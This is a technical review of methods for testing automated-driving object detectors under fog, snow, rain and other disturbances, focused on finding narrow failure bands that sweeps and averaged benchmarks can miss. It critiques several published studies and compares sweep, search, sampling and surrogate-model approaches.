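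The method needs many more tests as parameters are added. With five parameters, L = 20 and a margin of 0.4 everywhere, each test clears a ball of radius 0.02, and a cubic grid needs 56 tests per parameter, or a total of about 551 million. Carpenter and colleagues call such a grid "prohibitively large" and sample at random instead, which lets them estimate the share they have cleared.

Arcaini and colleagues limit how sharply the accuracy curve can bend instead of how steeply it can fall. Between two tested levels they draw two parabolas, one curving up and one curving down, and assume the true curve lies between them. If either parabola crosses the accuracy threshold, or the accuracies at the two levels lie on opposite sides of it, they test the midpoint and repeat on both halves. In one example with an irregular curve, the true robustness was 80.4%. Their method estimated 81.2% from 34 levels,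 while 50 evenly spaced levels gave 77.9%.

They can also give a maximum error, but only by assuming that the parabolas contain the curve. That assumption is plausible for accuracy averaged over 1,000 images, because one image changing from right to wrong moves the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. It doesn't hold for a single scene, where accuracy jumps from 100% to 0.

### Why a usable bound is hard to obtain

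Carpenter and colleagues point out that neural networks are Lipschitz-continuous functions, so some finite L exists for the network itself, but it is difficult to find one small enough to be useful. A simple way to bound L is to work out how much each layer can magnify a change in its input and multiply the results. If each of 50 layers can at most double a change, the bound is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The true value may be far lower, because the layers' worst cases rarely coincide, but proving this for a large network takes a lot of computation. Carpenter and colleagues mention tools that compute tighter bounds and training methods that keep L low. A tester who receives a finished detector too large for the tools can use neither.

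The true value may also be high. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous", though a continuous function can also be that steep. However, they searched for the most damaging change, whereas fog changes an image in only one way. The score may well vary much more slowly as fog thickens, but a tester would need a separate argument to show that.

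The detector's output also depends on software that runs after the network, removing duplicate boxes and applying the cut-off. When two candidate boxes have almost equal scores, a tiny change can decide which one is kept, making the final box jump, and no finite L covers a jump. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* makes the same exception for a wall, where a moving object's behaviour changes abruptly. The disturbance filter can also jump, as Pettersen and Zhu suspect of the rain and snow filters they used.

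Estimating L from the tests themselves can be circular. Suppose the five-level sweep gives scores of 0.9 at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.2 at 0.8 and 0.1 at 1.0. The steepest measured change is 0.7 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimate of L is 3.5. Each score of 0.9 would then rule out failures within 0.11 on either side. The unaltered image and the test at 0.2 would together rule out failures everywhere between them, including the band in which the detector does fail. The estimate is too low because no test fell inside that band.

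### Setting up a sweep to catch a failure band

Without a usable L, the tester has to rely on the tests alone. The sweep must include low strengths, space its levels no further apart than the width of the narrowest band that matters, record each scene's result separately, and continue after a failure or a pass. Fine spacing alone is not enough, since even 1,000 levels between 0.2 and 1.0 would miss the band in haze.

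The tester decides how narrow a failure band the sweep must find, and the safety case should give that width and the reason for it. A sweep with a spacing of 0.025 is guaranteed to find a band only if the band is at least that wide. For example, a detector that failed from 0.005 to 0.02 would pass at both 0 and 0.025.

For each scene, software can flag any failure where the system passes at a greater disturbance strength. The tester then checks each flagged scene to distinguish a bounding box that moved by a pixel from a pedestrian who disappeared from the object list. If the disturbance includes random raindrops or noise, rerunning the scene with different random patterns shows whether the failure depends on the pattern.

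On the foggy street, five distances and four sun elevations make 20 scenes. Testing each scene at 41 fog levels, 1.5 percentage points apart, takes 820 runs instead of 80. This is easy in a simulator but hardly possible on a test track, where nobody can set the fog that precisely. The sweep also varies only the fog in fine steps. If the sun elevations are 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees, a detector that misses the pedestrian in haze only when the sun is between 3 and 10 degrees will pass all 820 runs.

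## What experiments show about weak and strong perturbations

Researchers have tested object detectors under artificial fog, snow and noise for years, but they mostly publish averages over many images. These averages can hide a failure band, where a detector fails at some disturbance strengths and recovers at higher ones. Two studies from 2026 come closer to showing such a band. The first increases the disturbance in small steps on each image, and the second disturbs the sensors of a real car on a public street, but neither study's design could reveal one.

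### Benchmarks that average over levels

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the altered photographs of ImageNet-C to object detection. They applied 15 kinds of disturbance, each at five levels, to three standard datasets, and summed up each detector in one number:

mean performance = sum of the scores for all kinds and levels / (15 × 5)

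On perturbed images, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, kept about 60% of its normal score on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs, but only 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. These figures average the scores across perturbation levels, so they don't show how performance changes from weak to strong perturbations. A detector that scores 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 from the weakest level to the strongest has the same mean, 30, as one that scores 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, even though the second does worst under the mildest perturbations.

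Michaelis and colleagues also used a version of Cityscapes with realistic artificial fog at three densities, with attenuation coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. Visibility is roughly 3 divided by these values, or 600, 300 and 150 metres. Even the thinnest fog removes 18% of the contrast of a pedestrian at 40 metres, and they tested no thinner fog.

Newer work has similar gaps. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares many detectors but plots their scores under common disturbances only at severity 3. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) varies the severity. The average precision of four recent detectors fell steadily as a mixture of disturbances grew stronger, and the same happened with most disturbances applied individually. This is good evidence that stronger disturbances are worse on average, but much weaker evidence about single scenes.

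### First failures in small steps

Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Seven filters from Automold, a software library for road images, added fog, rain, snow, shadow or sun flare, or brightened or darkened the image. For each image and filter, they raised the filter's strength in steps of 2.5% and stopped at the first failure. The table gives the average strength at the first failure, where 100% for brightening means that Faster R-CNN never failed.

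| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Shadow | 51.2% | 19.5% | 20.2% | 10.4% |
| Sun flare | 84.4% | 52.7% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Brightening | 100% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Darkening | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| **All seven** | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

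The low average failure strengths matter most for choosing levels. In snow and shadow, three of the four detectors first failed at an average strength of about 20% or less, so a five-level sweep that starts at 20% would begin near or above the average first failure. For Detectron2 in snow, the standard deviation (20.1 percentage points) is larger than the average, which suggests that the detector failed on many images within the first few steps but on a few only much later.

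However, Pettersen and Zhu define failure in an odd way, because they score only the object that the detector recognises with the highest confidence. If an image shows a bus and a pedestrian, and the detector is more confident about the bus, snow could make it miss the pedestrian without the method recording a failure. If an image shows two cars with confidences of 0.91 and 0.90, a little snow could swap their order, and the method would record a failure although the detector still finds both. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that using one object may have caused errors, and show a car that Faster R-CNN covered with several boxes.

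The scores are probably too optimistic for small pedestrians. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors that search for objects named in text, reports that large objects survive disturbances better than small ones. The detectors also performed very well on images containing fewer than three objects. In a street scene, the best-recognised object is probably large and near, but the object that matters may be a person 100 pixels high.

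Pettersen and Zhu report 57,400 synthetic images, but applying seven filters at 41 strengths (including zero) to 100 images gives 28,700, exactly half. They applied the same filters to another 100 images in a second experiment, on detectors for a racing car. The reported total may cover both experiments, but it doesn't affect the averages in the table.

### Why 70% fog is not a safety limit

Pettersen and Zhu infer from Faster R-CNN's average first failure at a fog strength of 0.70 that it can be expected to fail in fog above 70%, and call the figure "actionable safety information". A manufacturer would be wrong to take 70% as the limit of safe operation, because the detector already fails on many images in weaker fog. If the first failures follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 18.4 points, it has failed on about 14% of the images by 50% fog and on half of them by 70%.

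The weak end is worse, because those two numbers barely constrain it. With an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 18.4 points, as many as six of the 100 images could have failed at the first step, 2.5%. A manufacturer would need the individual results, or at least the lowest ones, to rule that out. Pettersen and Zhu recommend using the standard deviation alongside the average, and note that someone still has to convert filter strength into metres of visibility.

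Nor does the average show that the detector fails in all thicker fog, because the search stopped at the first failure on each image.

### The dip in light snow

Pettersen and Zhu plotted the detectors' average confidence against perturbation strength. In fog, confidence declined gradually. In rain, it fell in two sudden steps, at about 40% and 60%. In snow, it dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% for all four detectors, then climbed back gradually as the snow got heavier, which was the closest thing to a recovery in the study.

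All of the detectors lost confidence at the same strengths, so Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the cause is the abrupt onset of the artificial snow, not a particular model. The way such filters work makes this plausible. Albumentations, a software library for altering images, credits Automold for its simpler snow method, which compares the brightness of each pixel with a threshold. According to Albumentations' *RandomSnow* page, a separate coefficient, 2.5 by default, sets how much the selected pixels brighten. A pixel with a brightness of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would jump to 0.75 as soon as the threshold selected it. If Automold's own filter works in the same way, "2.5% snow" changes a few pixels a lot and does not resemble a few snowflakes in the air.

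But the simultaneous drop doesn't prove that the filter is at fault. All four detectors learned from ordinary photographs and might all perform poorly on images with scattered bright specks. A tester could separate the two explanations by measuring how much the image changes at each step. If the change from 0 to 2.5% is far larger than the change from 2.5 to 5%, the filter is probably at fault. If the two changes are about equal, the detectors are more sensitive to the first one.

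A drop in confidence also does not necessarily mean a missed detection. With a cut-off of 0.5, a pedestrian whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 stays on the object list. The average could have dropped because confidence fell slightly in every image or because it fell to zero in a few, and only the second would be a serious problem. The average could also rise again without any improvement in detection if images with no detections are excluded instead of counted as zero.

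A network can also regain confidence as a perturbation gets stronger without starting to recognise things again. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2018) randomly turned a growing share of the pixels in photographs black or white and recorded the confidence of several image classifiers. NASNetAlarge became less confident until 60% of the pixels had changed, then more confident again. On pure noise it was more confident than on the undisturbed photographs, and it always answered "window screen". This may not happen with a detector in snow, because a detector can output no box, whereas a classifier has to choose a label. Still, to show a recovery, a tester has to check the label and the box at each perturbation strength.

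Running the detectors on the snow images at all 41 strengths would show whether any image goes from a match to a failure and back to a match.

### Seventy-two disturbances and a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) collected 41 camera disturbances, at five levels each, and 31 lidar disturbances, at three levels each. They tested them on recordings, then on the car's own computer, and finally on the road.

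The camera images went to a neural network modelled on DAVE-2, which turns an image directly into a steering command. The lidar data went to Autoware Mini, a conventional driving system that removes ground points, groups the remaining points by proximity, and draws a box around each group. Neither is a trained object detector, since the camera network outputs only steering and the lidar software finds objects by geometry instead of learned appearance. This is the study's main limit as evidence about learned perception, and it applies to all of the results below.

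For the offline tests, the team used a drive of 128 seconds with 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans. They measured how far the disturbed steering commands strayed from the undisturbed ones, as the average of the squared difference. The error responded to severity in several ways:

| As severity rises, the steering error | Camera disturbances | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| rises steadily | 32 | |
| hardly changes | 3 | Contrast, zoom blur, high-pass filtering |
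| falls | 1 | An overlay of object outlines |
| peaks at a middle level | 2 | Zigzag patterns, lightning |
| rises overall, but irregularly | 4 | False colours |

These counts add up to 42, one more than the team's list of camera disturbances. The list is probably right, since 41 × 5 + 31 × 3 gives the 298 offline tests the team reports. Either way, about three quarters of the disturbances behaved as most testers would expect. For the handful that didn't, testing only the strongest level would miss the worst result.

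Each error is an average over the whole drive, so even the 32 steady cases may include reversals on single images. An average can also hide large errors. Changing the white balance had almost no effect on average, but at one moment it changed the steering command by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel.

For lidar, the team measured the share of objects that the software still found. This share fell steadily as severity increased for every disturbance except two detailed simulations of snow.

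### What happened on the road

A disturbance can only be used in a moving car if the computer can apply it fast enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues allowed 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 milliseconds per lidar scan. These limits ruled out 11 lidar disturbances and five camera disturbances. One of the camera disturbances was fog, which took 288 milliseconds, so the road tests did not cover cameras in fog.

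The team drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along an urban street without lane markings, where parked cars partly blocked the lane. They began each series at the highest severity and moved down a level only after a failure. The car completed the route at the highest level with 21 of the remaining 36 camera disturbances and failed at that level with the other 15. Artificial snowflakes made the steering so erratic that the car could not start properly at levels 2 to 5, and it completed the route only at level 1. With false colours, it hit obstacles at levels 3 to 5 and succeeded at level 2.

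This procedure saves time on a public street, but it assumes that a car passing one level would also pass every lower one. For the 21 disturbances that the car passed at level 5 on the first try, levels 1 to 4 went untested (84 combinations), so the results could not have shown whether the car would fail at level 1 despite passing at level 5.

The assumption even appears in the write-up. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that three lidar disturbances, including randomly thinning out the points, "succeed at all intensities", but their results table shows a run only at the highest level.

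The team appears to have run each level only once, since it made 119 road tests for 56 disturbances, so chance may have decided some of the outcomes. In a later experiment, the camera network drove on a wet road three times. It left the road once, collided once and completed the route once. If single runs vary this much, a failure at one level and a pass at another may have nothing to do with severity, and a tester looking for a failure band would have to repeat each level several times.

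Offline results predicted failures on the road poorly. The team ranked camera disturbances and their levels by offline steering error and also by failures on the road. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.56. None of the five worst cases offline was among the five worst on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, and two of the five worst cases offline were also among the five worst on the road.

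Some of the individual mismatches are striking:

- High-pass filtering, which removes the smooth parts of an image, had one of the smaller steering errors, but the car still collided after 96% of the route at the highest level.
- Artificial raindrops had a much larger error, and the car completed the route at the highest level.
- Impulse noise left the lidar software with about 96% of its detections, yet the car failed at all three levels.
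- Randomly thinning the lidar points and removing whole laser beams each left about three quarters of the detections. The car completed the route with the thinned points at the highest level but collided at two levels when beams were missing.

Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles sometimes disappeared briefly from the lidar output. They suspect that this kept the planning software from settling on a path. In the successful runs, the software had information about nearby vehicles in at least 94% of cases on average, but a percentage of detections doesn't distinguish between misses scattered over a drive and several in a row just before a parked car.

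### Looking for a recovery on a single image

A limited search for published results showing a trained detector fail and then recover on the same scene found only averaged results. Such results may well exist, since many laboratories must have the data, but the evidence for failure bands in trained detectors is so far indirect.

A sweep can find a failure band if its levels are fine enough, but how often trained detectors have one is unknown. Testers who assume they never do are relying on averages, while those who assume they often do are relying on the snow curve and on results from other kinds of network. Since a fine sweep is easy to run in simulation, running one seems better than relying on either assumption.

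### Artefacts of the filter

Several mechanisms could make a detector fail in mild conditions and recover in stronger ones. The filter is the most obvious one and has the best evidence. Besides the sudden drops in snow and rain, this evidence includes a comparison by Lambertenghi and colleagues, who applied three different lidar fog filters to the same recording. Averaged over the three levels of each filter, the software kept 95%, 88% and 77% of its detections. Two of the filters use existing simulation methods, and the third is a quick approximation that the team wrote to run in the car. The same level number means different things in different filters, so changing the filter can matter more than changing the level.

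The filters can also differ from the weather they are named after. The camera network completed the road test with artificial raindrops at the highest level. It failed all three runs with real drops on the windscreen, although those runs were on a longer route. A tester who finds a failure band with one filter should repeat the sweep with another, and preferably with some real images. If the band disappears, the detector may be fine. A smooth, simple filter can also miss a problem that real weather causes.

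### Small shifts of the image

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that tiny changes to an image can have large effects even when no one searches for the most damaging change. They shifted or resized each of 1,000 photographs by one pixel, a difference people couldn't see, and compared the outputs of six image classifiers. In the worst cases, the classifier's top prediction changed for nearly 30% of the photographs.

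How often the network's answer changed depended on the method. For two versions of ResNet50, a network that many detectors use to process images, shifting the crop of an ordinary photograph changed the answer in 6% and 14% of cases. When Azulay and Weiss shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, which is less like the training images, the figures were 20% and 29%.

The cause lies partly in how these networks save computation. At several stages they keep only some positions in the image, such as every second one. Suppose a unit responds only when a wheel is exactly in the centre of its field of view. The network keeps that response if the wheel is centred on an even-numbered pixel, but discards it if the wheel moves by one pixel. A network that keeps one position in 60 along each side can guarantee the same answer for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss cite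 later work by Zhang (2019) that confirmed the answers stay the same for those shifts. Azulay and Weiss also considered smoothing the responses before discarding any, and training on more varied images, and found that both helped only partly.

As an object moved or grew smoothly, the correct class's score rose and fell in jagged steps, a pattern that produces narrow failure bands. The classifiers were from the 2010s, and newer detectors may behave better. Fog also doesn't move anything, so this mechanism is more relevant to distance, occlusion and a crooked camera. For example, a pedestrian 100 pixels high grows by two or three pixels when the car approaches from 40 to 39 metres away.

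The result also matters for setting up a fog sweep. If the simulator draws the pedestrian one pixel further left at 10% fog than at 20%, a miss at 10% may be due to the shift rather than the fog. Running each fog level with several tiny shifts in the pedestrian's position would show which failures depend on the exact position.

### Scores near the cut-off

When a detector's confidence is close to the cut-off, small fluctuations can switch it between success and failure. Suppose the confidence falls by 0.02 with each perturbation level and also fluctuates by up to 0.03 in either direction. With a cut-off of 0.5, the outcome is uncertain at the three levels where the underlying confidence is 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, so the detector may fail, recover and fail again across them.

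This almost certainly happens in some real sweeps, but it doesn't explain a detector that fails in haze and then works through most of the range. The reversals it causes should be narrow and occur just below the strength beyond which the detector always fails. Testers can recognise them by recording the detector's confidence as well as whether it passes or fails.

Near-ties between candidate answers don't fully explain the sensitivity to shifts either. Azulay and Weiss also found that shifting a shrunken photograph by one pixel changed the probability one version of ResNet50 assigned to its original answer by 8.6 percentage points on average. That is too large a change for a swap between two almost equal candidates.

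### Training on strong disturbances only

A detector trained only on clear and densely foggy images might learn to handle both but do badly in lighter fog. This is plausible, but neither of the 2026 studies tests it.

Pettersen and Zhu compared four versions of a detector for traffic cones. Training with artificial weather and additional images of orange cones raised the average first-failure strength over all conditions from 83.9% to 89.6%. But in snow, the average was 72.4% for the original detector and at most 69.7% for the versions trained with artificial weather. Training on a disturbance can therefore make a detector less robust to it, at least by this measure. The comparison doesn't separate weak snow from strong snow in the training set, so it can't show whether a gap in the strengths caused the decline.

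Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their steering network with an altered copy of each training image, choosing the disturbance and its level at random. In tests with real mud, glare, raindrops and wet roads, the retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. Random levels are a sensible precaution because they expose the network to weak disturbances as well as strong ones. But no second network was trained only on strong levels, so we can't tell how much the weak ones contributed.

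That experiment would be simple to run with a detector. A developer could train one copy on clear images and fog from 0 to 60%, and another on clear images and fog from 30 to 60%, then test both as the fog increases in small steps. If only the second fails between 0 and 30%, the gap in its training is the likely cause.

### Contrast that vanishes and returns

A pedestrian can be harder to see in thin mist than in thicker fog, because fog brightens distant things more than near ones. A pedestrian who is slightly lighter than the hedge behind her will match it at some density, because the hedge brightens faster as the fog thickens. In thicker fog, the hedge fades to pale grey and she stands out again as a dark figure.

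Take a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with fog at 0.8, a coat at 0.4 and a hedge at 0.3. The pedestrian is 40 metres from the car and the hedge 100 metres. If t is the share of contrast that survives over 40 metres, t^2.5 survives over 100 metres, so the difference in brightness is

coat − hedge = 0.5 × t^2.5 − 0.4 × t

The next table compares this with the simple filter, which treats all distances alike. The percentages are the loss of contrast at the pedestrian's distance.

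| Fog | Visibility | Difference with the simple filter | Difference in real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | clear | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 540 m | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 40% | 235 m | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 130 m | 0.04 | −0.11 |

Suppose the detector needs a difference of at least 0.05 in either direction. With the simple filter, it passes at 0, 20 and 40% and fails at 60%, as a tester would expect. In real fog, it passes at 0, 40 and 60% but fails at 20%. It fails when visibility is between about 1,850 and 450 metres, then works again until visibility falls to about 60 metres.

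This calculation uses chosen numbers, and real pedestrians have faces, legs and colours that don't all match the hedge at once. Few experiments support it. *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports that changes in contrast seem to hurt detectors for infrared cameras more because infrared images have little contrast to begin with. That fits the idea that contrast matters, but the finding concerns averages. In the tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the contrast filter hardly affected the steering network at any level.

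The simple fog filter shrinks every difference in brightness by the same factor, so it can never make a pedestrian vanish and return. To test for that effect, a tester needs a filter that takes distance into account. Albumentations, for instance, offers both a filter that adds patches of fog without regard to depth and one that thickens fog with distance.

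## Methods that search or verify beyond fixed levels

A sweep in fine steps works well for fog alone, but a failure that also depends on the sun, the distance and the pedestrian's coat can take millions of tests to find on a grid. Testers can avoid many of these tests by using each result to choose the next test. For some networks, software can also prove a result for every strength in an interval.

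The detector from the section on monotonic failure is a useful test case for these methods. It works in clear air, fails at strengths from 0.02 to 0.10, works again up to 0.70, and fails above that.

### Searching for the most likely failure

In adaptive stress testing, a program adds disturbances to a simulation step by step and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an early use by Lee and colleagues, who searched for the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision between aircraft equipped with a prototype avoidance system. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to perception.

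The program starts with a recorded lidar scene. At each time step it picks a random seed, which determines one sample of rain, including which lidar points vanish or shift. The perception system processes the altered points, and the simulator returns the probability of that sample and whether the system failed. Each step without a failure adds the logarithm of the sample's probability to the score, and reaching the end of the scene without a failure subtracts a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more likely sequences of samples that lead to failure score higher. The program uses the scores to choose which sequences to extend next.

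In a simple example, Delecki and colleagues let each lidar point on one car disappear with a probability of 0.1. If n of its m points disappear, the probability is

p = 0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m − n)

Each additional missing point makes the sample nine times less likely, so the most likely failure is the one with the fewest missing points. The search found a failure after removing 15 points, all at the third time step. The detector's estimate of the car's heading then changed by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. For comparison, an attack called Iterative Salience Occlusion, which removes the points that contribute most to a detection, removed 112 points.

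The main experiment added simulated rain to 123 clear-weather scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. A failure meant that the system misplaced a tracked vehicle by more than 2 metres, lost track of it, or predicted a path for it that ended more than 15 metres from the true one. The table shows the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

| Rain | Adaptive stress testing | Random search |
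|---|---|---|
| Heavy (20, 30 or 40 mm/h) | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Mild (5, 10 or 15 mm/h) | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Mild, counting only wrong predictions | 29.3% | 21.9% |

Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60. The difference between their results would probably be a little smaller if both had equal time. The attack found failures in 69.1% of scenes, but it removed far more of the affected vehicles' points, took 200 minutes per scene, and found no wrong predictions.

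Adaptive stress testing doesn't assume that stronger disturbances are always more likely to cause failure. It also favours weak disturbances where they are more common than strong ones, so it is better suited to finding a failure in haze than a sweep that concentrates on dense fog is. However, the program chose from fixed rain rates that did not include 2 mm/h, so it could not have found a failure that occurs only at that rate. Its score also doesn't measure how close a sequence came to failing, so until the program finds its first failure, it has little to guide it towards a narrow band of conditions that cause failure.

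The search found failures in 39 scenes under mild rain and 63 under heavy rain. A scene that failed only in mild rain would be a good place to look for a failure band, but these totals don't show whether any scene did.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They added errors to the perceived position of a car cutting in ahead, so the experiment included no detector. In 2,000 random runs the truck never collided. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs, and each collision cost about two cents in computing.

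But these collisions mostly followed the same pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. A tester who finds 284 collisions this way may have found only one weakness. If our detector fails in both haze and dense fog, a search with this problem could keep finding the failures in dense fog and never find those in haze.

Warner and colleagues also tried a generative model, which they trained repeatedly on the 30% of runs in which the truck came closest to the car. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, at about 52 cents each, but the failures it found were more varied and more likely to occur.

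With no collisions in the 2,000 random runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of runs would end in a collision under the assumed position errors. An adaptive search that finds no collisions is hard to interpret because its runs aren't independent samples and so don't provide such a bound.

### Searching for the smallest disturbance

In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) search for the weakest disturbances that make a detector fail. Their detectors find screws for a robot that takes old laptops apart at the Danish Technological Institute. We therefore can't infer much about driving from the failure rates, but the method could be used on a pedestrian detector.

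The PROBE tool adds a soft-edged coloured spot to an image. Seven numbers describe the spot: two for its position, one each for its radius and softness, and three for the changes in red, green and blue, each limited to 48 on a scale of 255. PROBE tries to simultaneously minimise the detector's confidence in the correct objects, the overlap between the detector's boxes and the true ones, and the size of the disturbance, which is the share of the image that the spot covers multiplied by the spot's relative strength.

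Usually no single spot is best on all three measures, because a strong spot makes the detector fail while a faint one may barely affect it. PROBE therefore gives priority to *Pareto-optimal* spots, those for which no other spot is at least as good on all three measures and better on one. It starts with 40 random spots, combines and alters them to make new ones, selects the best 40, and repeats this for 500 generations, which takes 20,000 runs of the detector per image. Isaku and colleagues gave random search the same number of runs and repeated both searches ten times.

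| Detector's training images | Spots that caused a failure, PROBE | Random search | Average size of failing spots, PROBE | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.0112 | 0.0152 |
| Screws and similar objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |
| Also screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0039 | 0.0152 |

PROBE found 2.7 to 6.9 times as many failures, with smaller disturbances. The percentages are shares of the final spots, including faint ones that leave the detector working, so they don't measure the share of images on which the detector can fail. They probably also make the detectors look more reliable than they are, because the images came from the training data. On 25 new images, PROBE's failure rates were 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%.

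The method would work well for our detector in fog if fog strength were the only parameter. Forty random values would have a 96% chance of including at least one in the band from 0.02 to 0.10. The search would tend to keep that value, because it combines a weak disturbance with low confidence, and then move towards the band's lower edge. With seven parameters, however, random values are much less likely to hit a narrow failure region. The search then depends on confidence or overlap getting worse gradually near the region, so it gets no guidance from a detector that stays at full confidence until it suddenly fails.

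PROBE would also discard the evidence that the detector recovers. A pass at 0.5 has a stronger disturbance and a higher confidence than a failure at 0.03, so it is worse by the tool's measures. A tester who wants to know where the band ends has to test upwards from the failure at 0.03. If PROBE finds no failure, the tester knows only that 20,000 attempts on that image didn't cause one.

*Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) uses a simpler reward for small disturbances when rotating images. A failure at 5 degrees earns 10,000 points, and each further 5 degrees halves the reward, leaving less than a tenth of a point at 90 degrees. Spieker and Gotlieb expected large rotations to cause more mistakes, but the reward works without that assumption. The method can't find a failure at 1 degree because its smallest step is 5 degrees.

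*Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) limits the strength of each disturbance before searching for harmful combinations. It sets each limit at the strength where the average overlap across the dataset has fallen by about 1%. Despite the title, this is a search, so it doesn't prove that there are no failures. It concentrates on strengths that look almost harmless on average, where a failure band in a few scenes is easy to overlook.

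### Random values within a combinatorial plan

*SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues) keeps the combinatorial coverage that testers already use but replaces the fixed levels of continuous parameters, such as speed, with ranges. The resulting *semi-concrete scenarios* still fix every discrete parameter, such as the type of vehicle ahead.

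The tester generates enough semi-concrete scenarios to cover every feature or every pair of features, then draws a random value from each parameter's range. In one version, the software draws from the full range. In the other, it divides the range into three parts and also covers these parts or pairs of them. Birkemeyer and colleagues compared both versions with the usual method, in which an expert chooses one fixed value for each part.

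They tested an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, in a simulator. They made 50 faulty versions of it and counted how many each set of tests detected.

| Method | Scenarios to cover every feature | Faults found compared with fixed values | Scenarios to cover every pair | Faults found compared with fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expert values | 7 | | 80 | |
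| Random, full range | 5 | More (p = 0.042) | 30 | No clear difference (p = 1.0) |
| Random, within each part | 7 | Possibly more (p < 0.069) | 80 | More (p < 0.005) |

Thirty scenarios with full ranges did about as well as 80 with fixed values. With the same 80 scenarios, random values found more faults than fixed ones. Coverage was complete in every case, so the differences come from the choice of values and the number of tests.

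Birkemeyer and colleagues also let the software redraw values up to 50 times if no object came into the sensor's view within ten seconds. Redrawing clearly helped only the smallest test set, which had five scenarios. The team injected the faults into conventional control software, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds weaknesses in a trained detector.

The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the failure set. Suppose a tester divides fog strength into three equal parts. A random value from the lowest part has a 24% chance of falling in our detector's band, and the chance that at least one of ten such values does is 94%. A fixed value in the middle of that part, about 0.17, would miss the band every time. These odds apply only if the band exists in all ten scenarios.

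If every test passes, the tester can use the sampling formulas for random tests to put an upper bound on the share of the range that fails, but can't rule out a narrow band of failures.

### Predicting the tests nobody ran

A surrogate model predicts the results at untested points from the results at tested ones. This helps when a single simulation takes minutes, because the surrogate can estimate thousands of results in a second. *AutoODD* (2025) lists several uses of surrogates in testing autonomous systems, including searching for failures in controllers and ranking scenario parameters by their effect on safety.

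The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, which gives each untested point a predicted value and a standard deviation. As *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes, testers fit the model to the results so far, use its predictions and standard deviations to choose the next test, run it, add the result, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The predictions depend on how similar the model assumes neighbouring points to be. A common formula for the correlation between the scores at strengths s and t is

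correlation = exp(−(s − t)² / (2ℓ²))

The *length scale* ℓ determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance. If ℓ is large, the model expects a smooth curve.

Suppose our detector has a confidence of 0.9 at strengths 0 and 0.2, and the cut-off is 0.5. Before any tests, the model expects a confidence of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Using just these two tests, it makes the following predictions for strength 0.06, where the detector actually fails:

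| Length scale | Predicted confidence | Standard deviation | What the tester would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.04 | A failure is practically impossible |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A failure is as likely as a pass |

With the longer length scale, the surrogate misses the band and rules it out with great certainty, since the cut-off lies ten standard deviations below the prediction. With the shorter one, the surrogate is correctly uncertain at 0.06, because the tests at 0 and 0.2 provide almost no information about that point. But the tester then needs tests spaced about as closely as in a fine sweep, so the surrogate saves very few tests.

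Software usually estimates the length scale from the tests. This is circular in the same way as using the tests to estimate how fast a detector's score can change, because the curve looks smooth if no test has fallen in the band.

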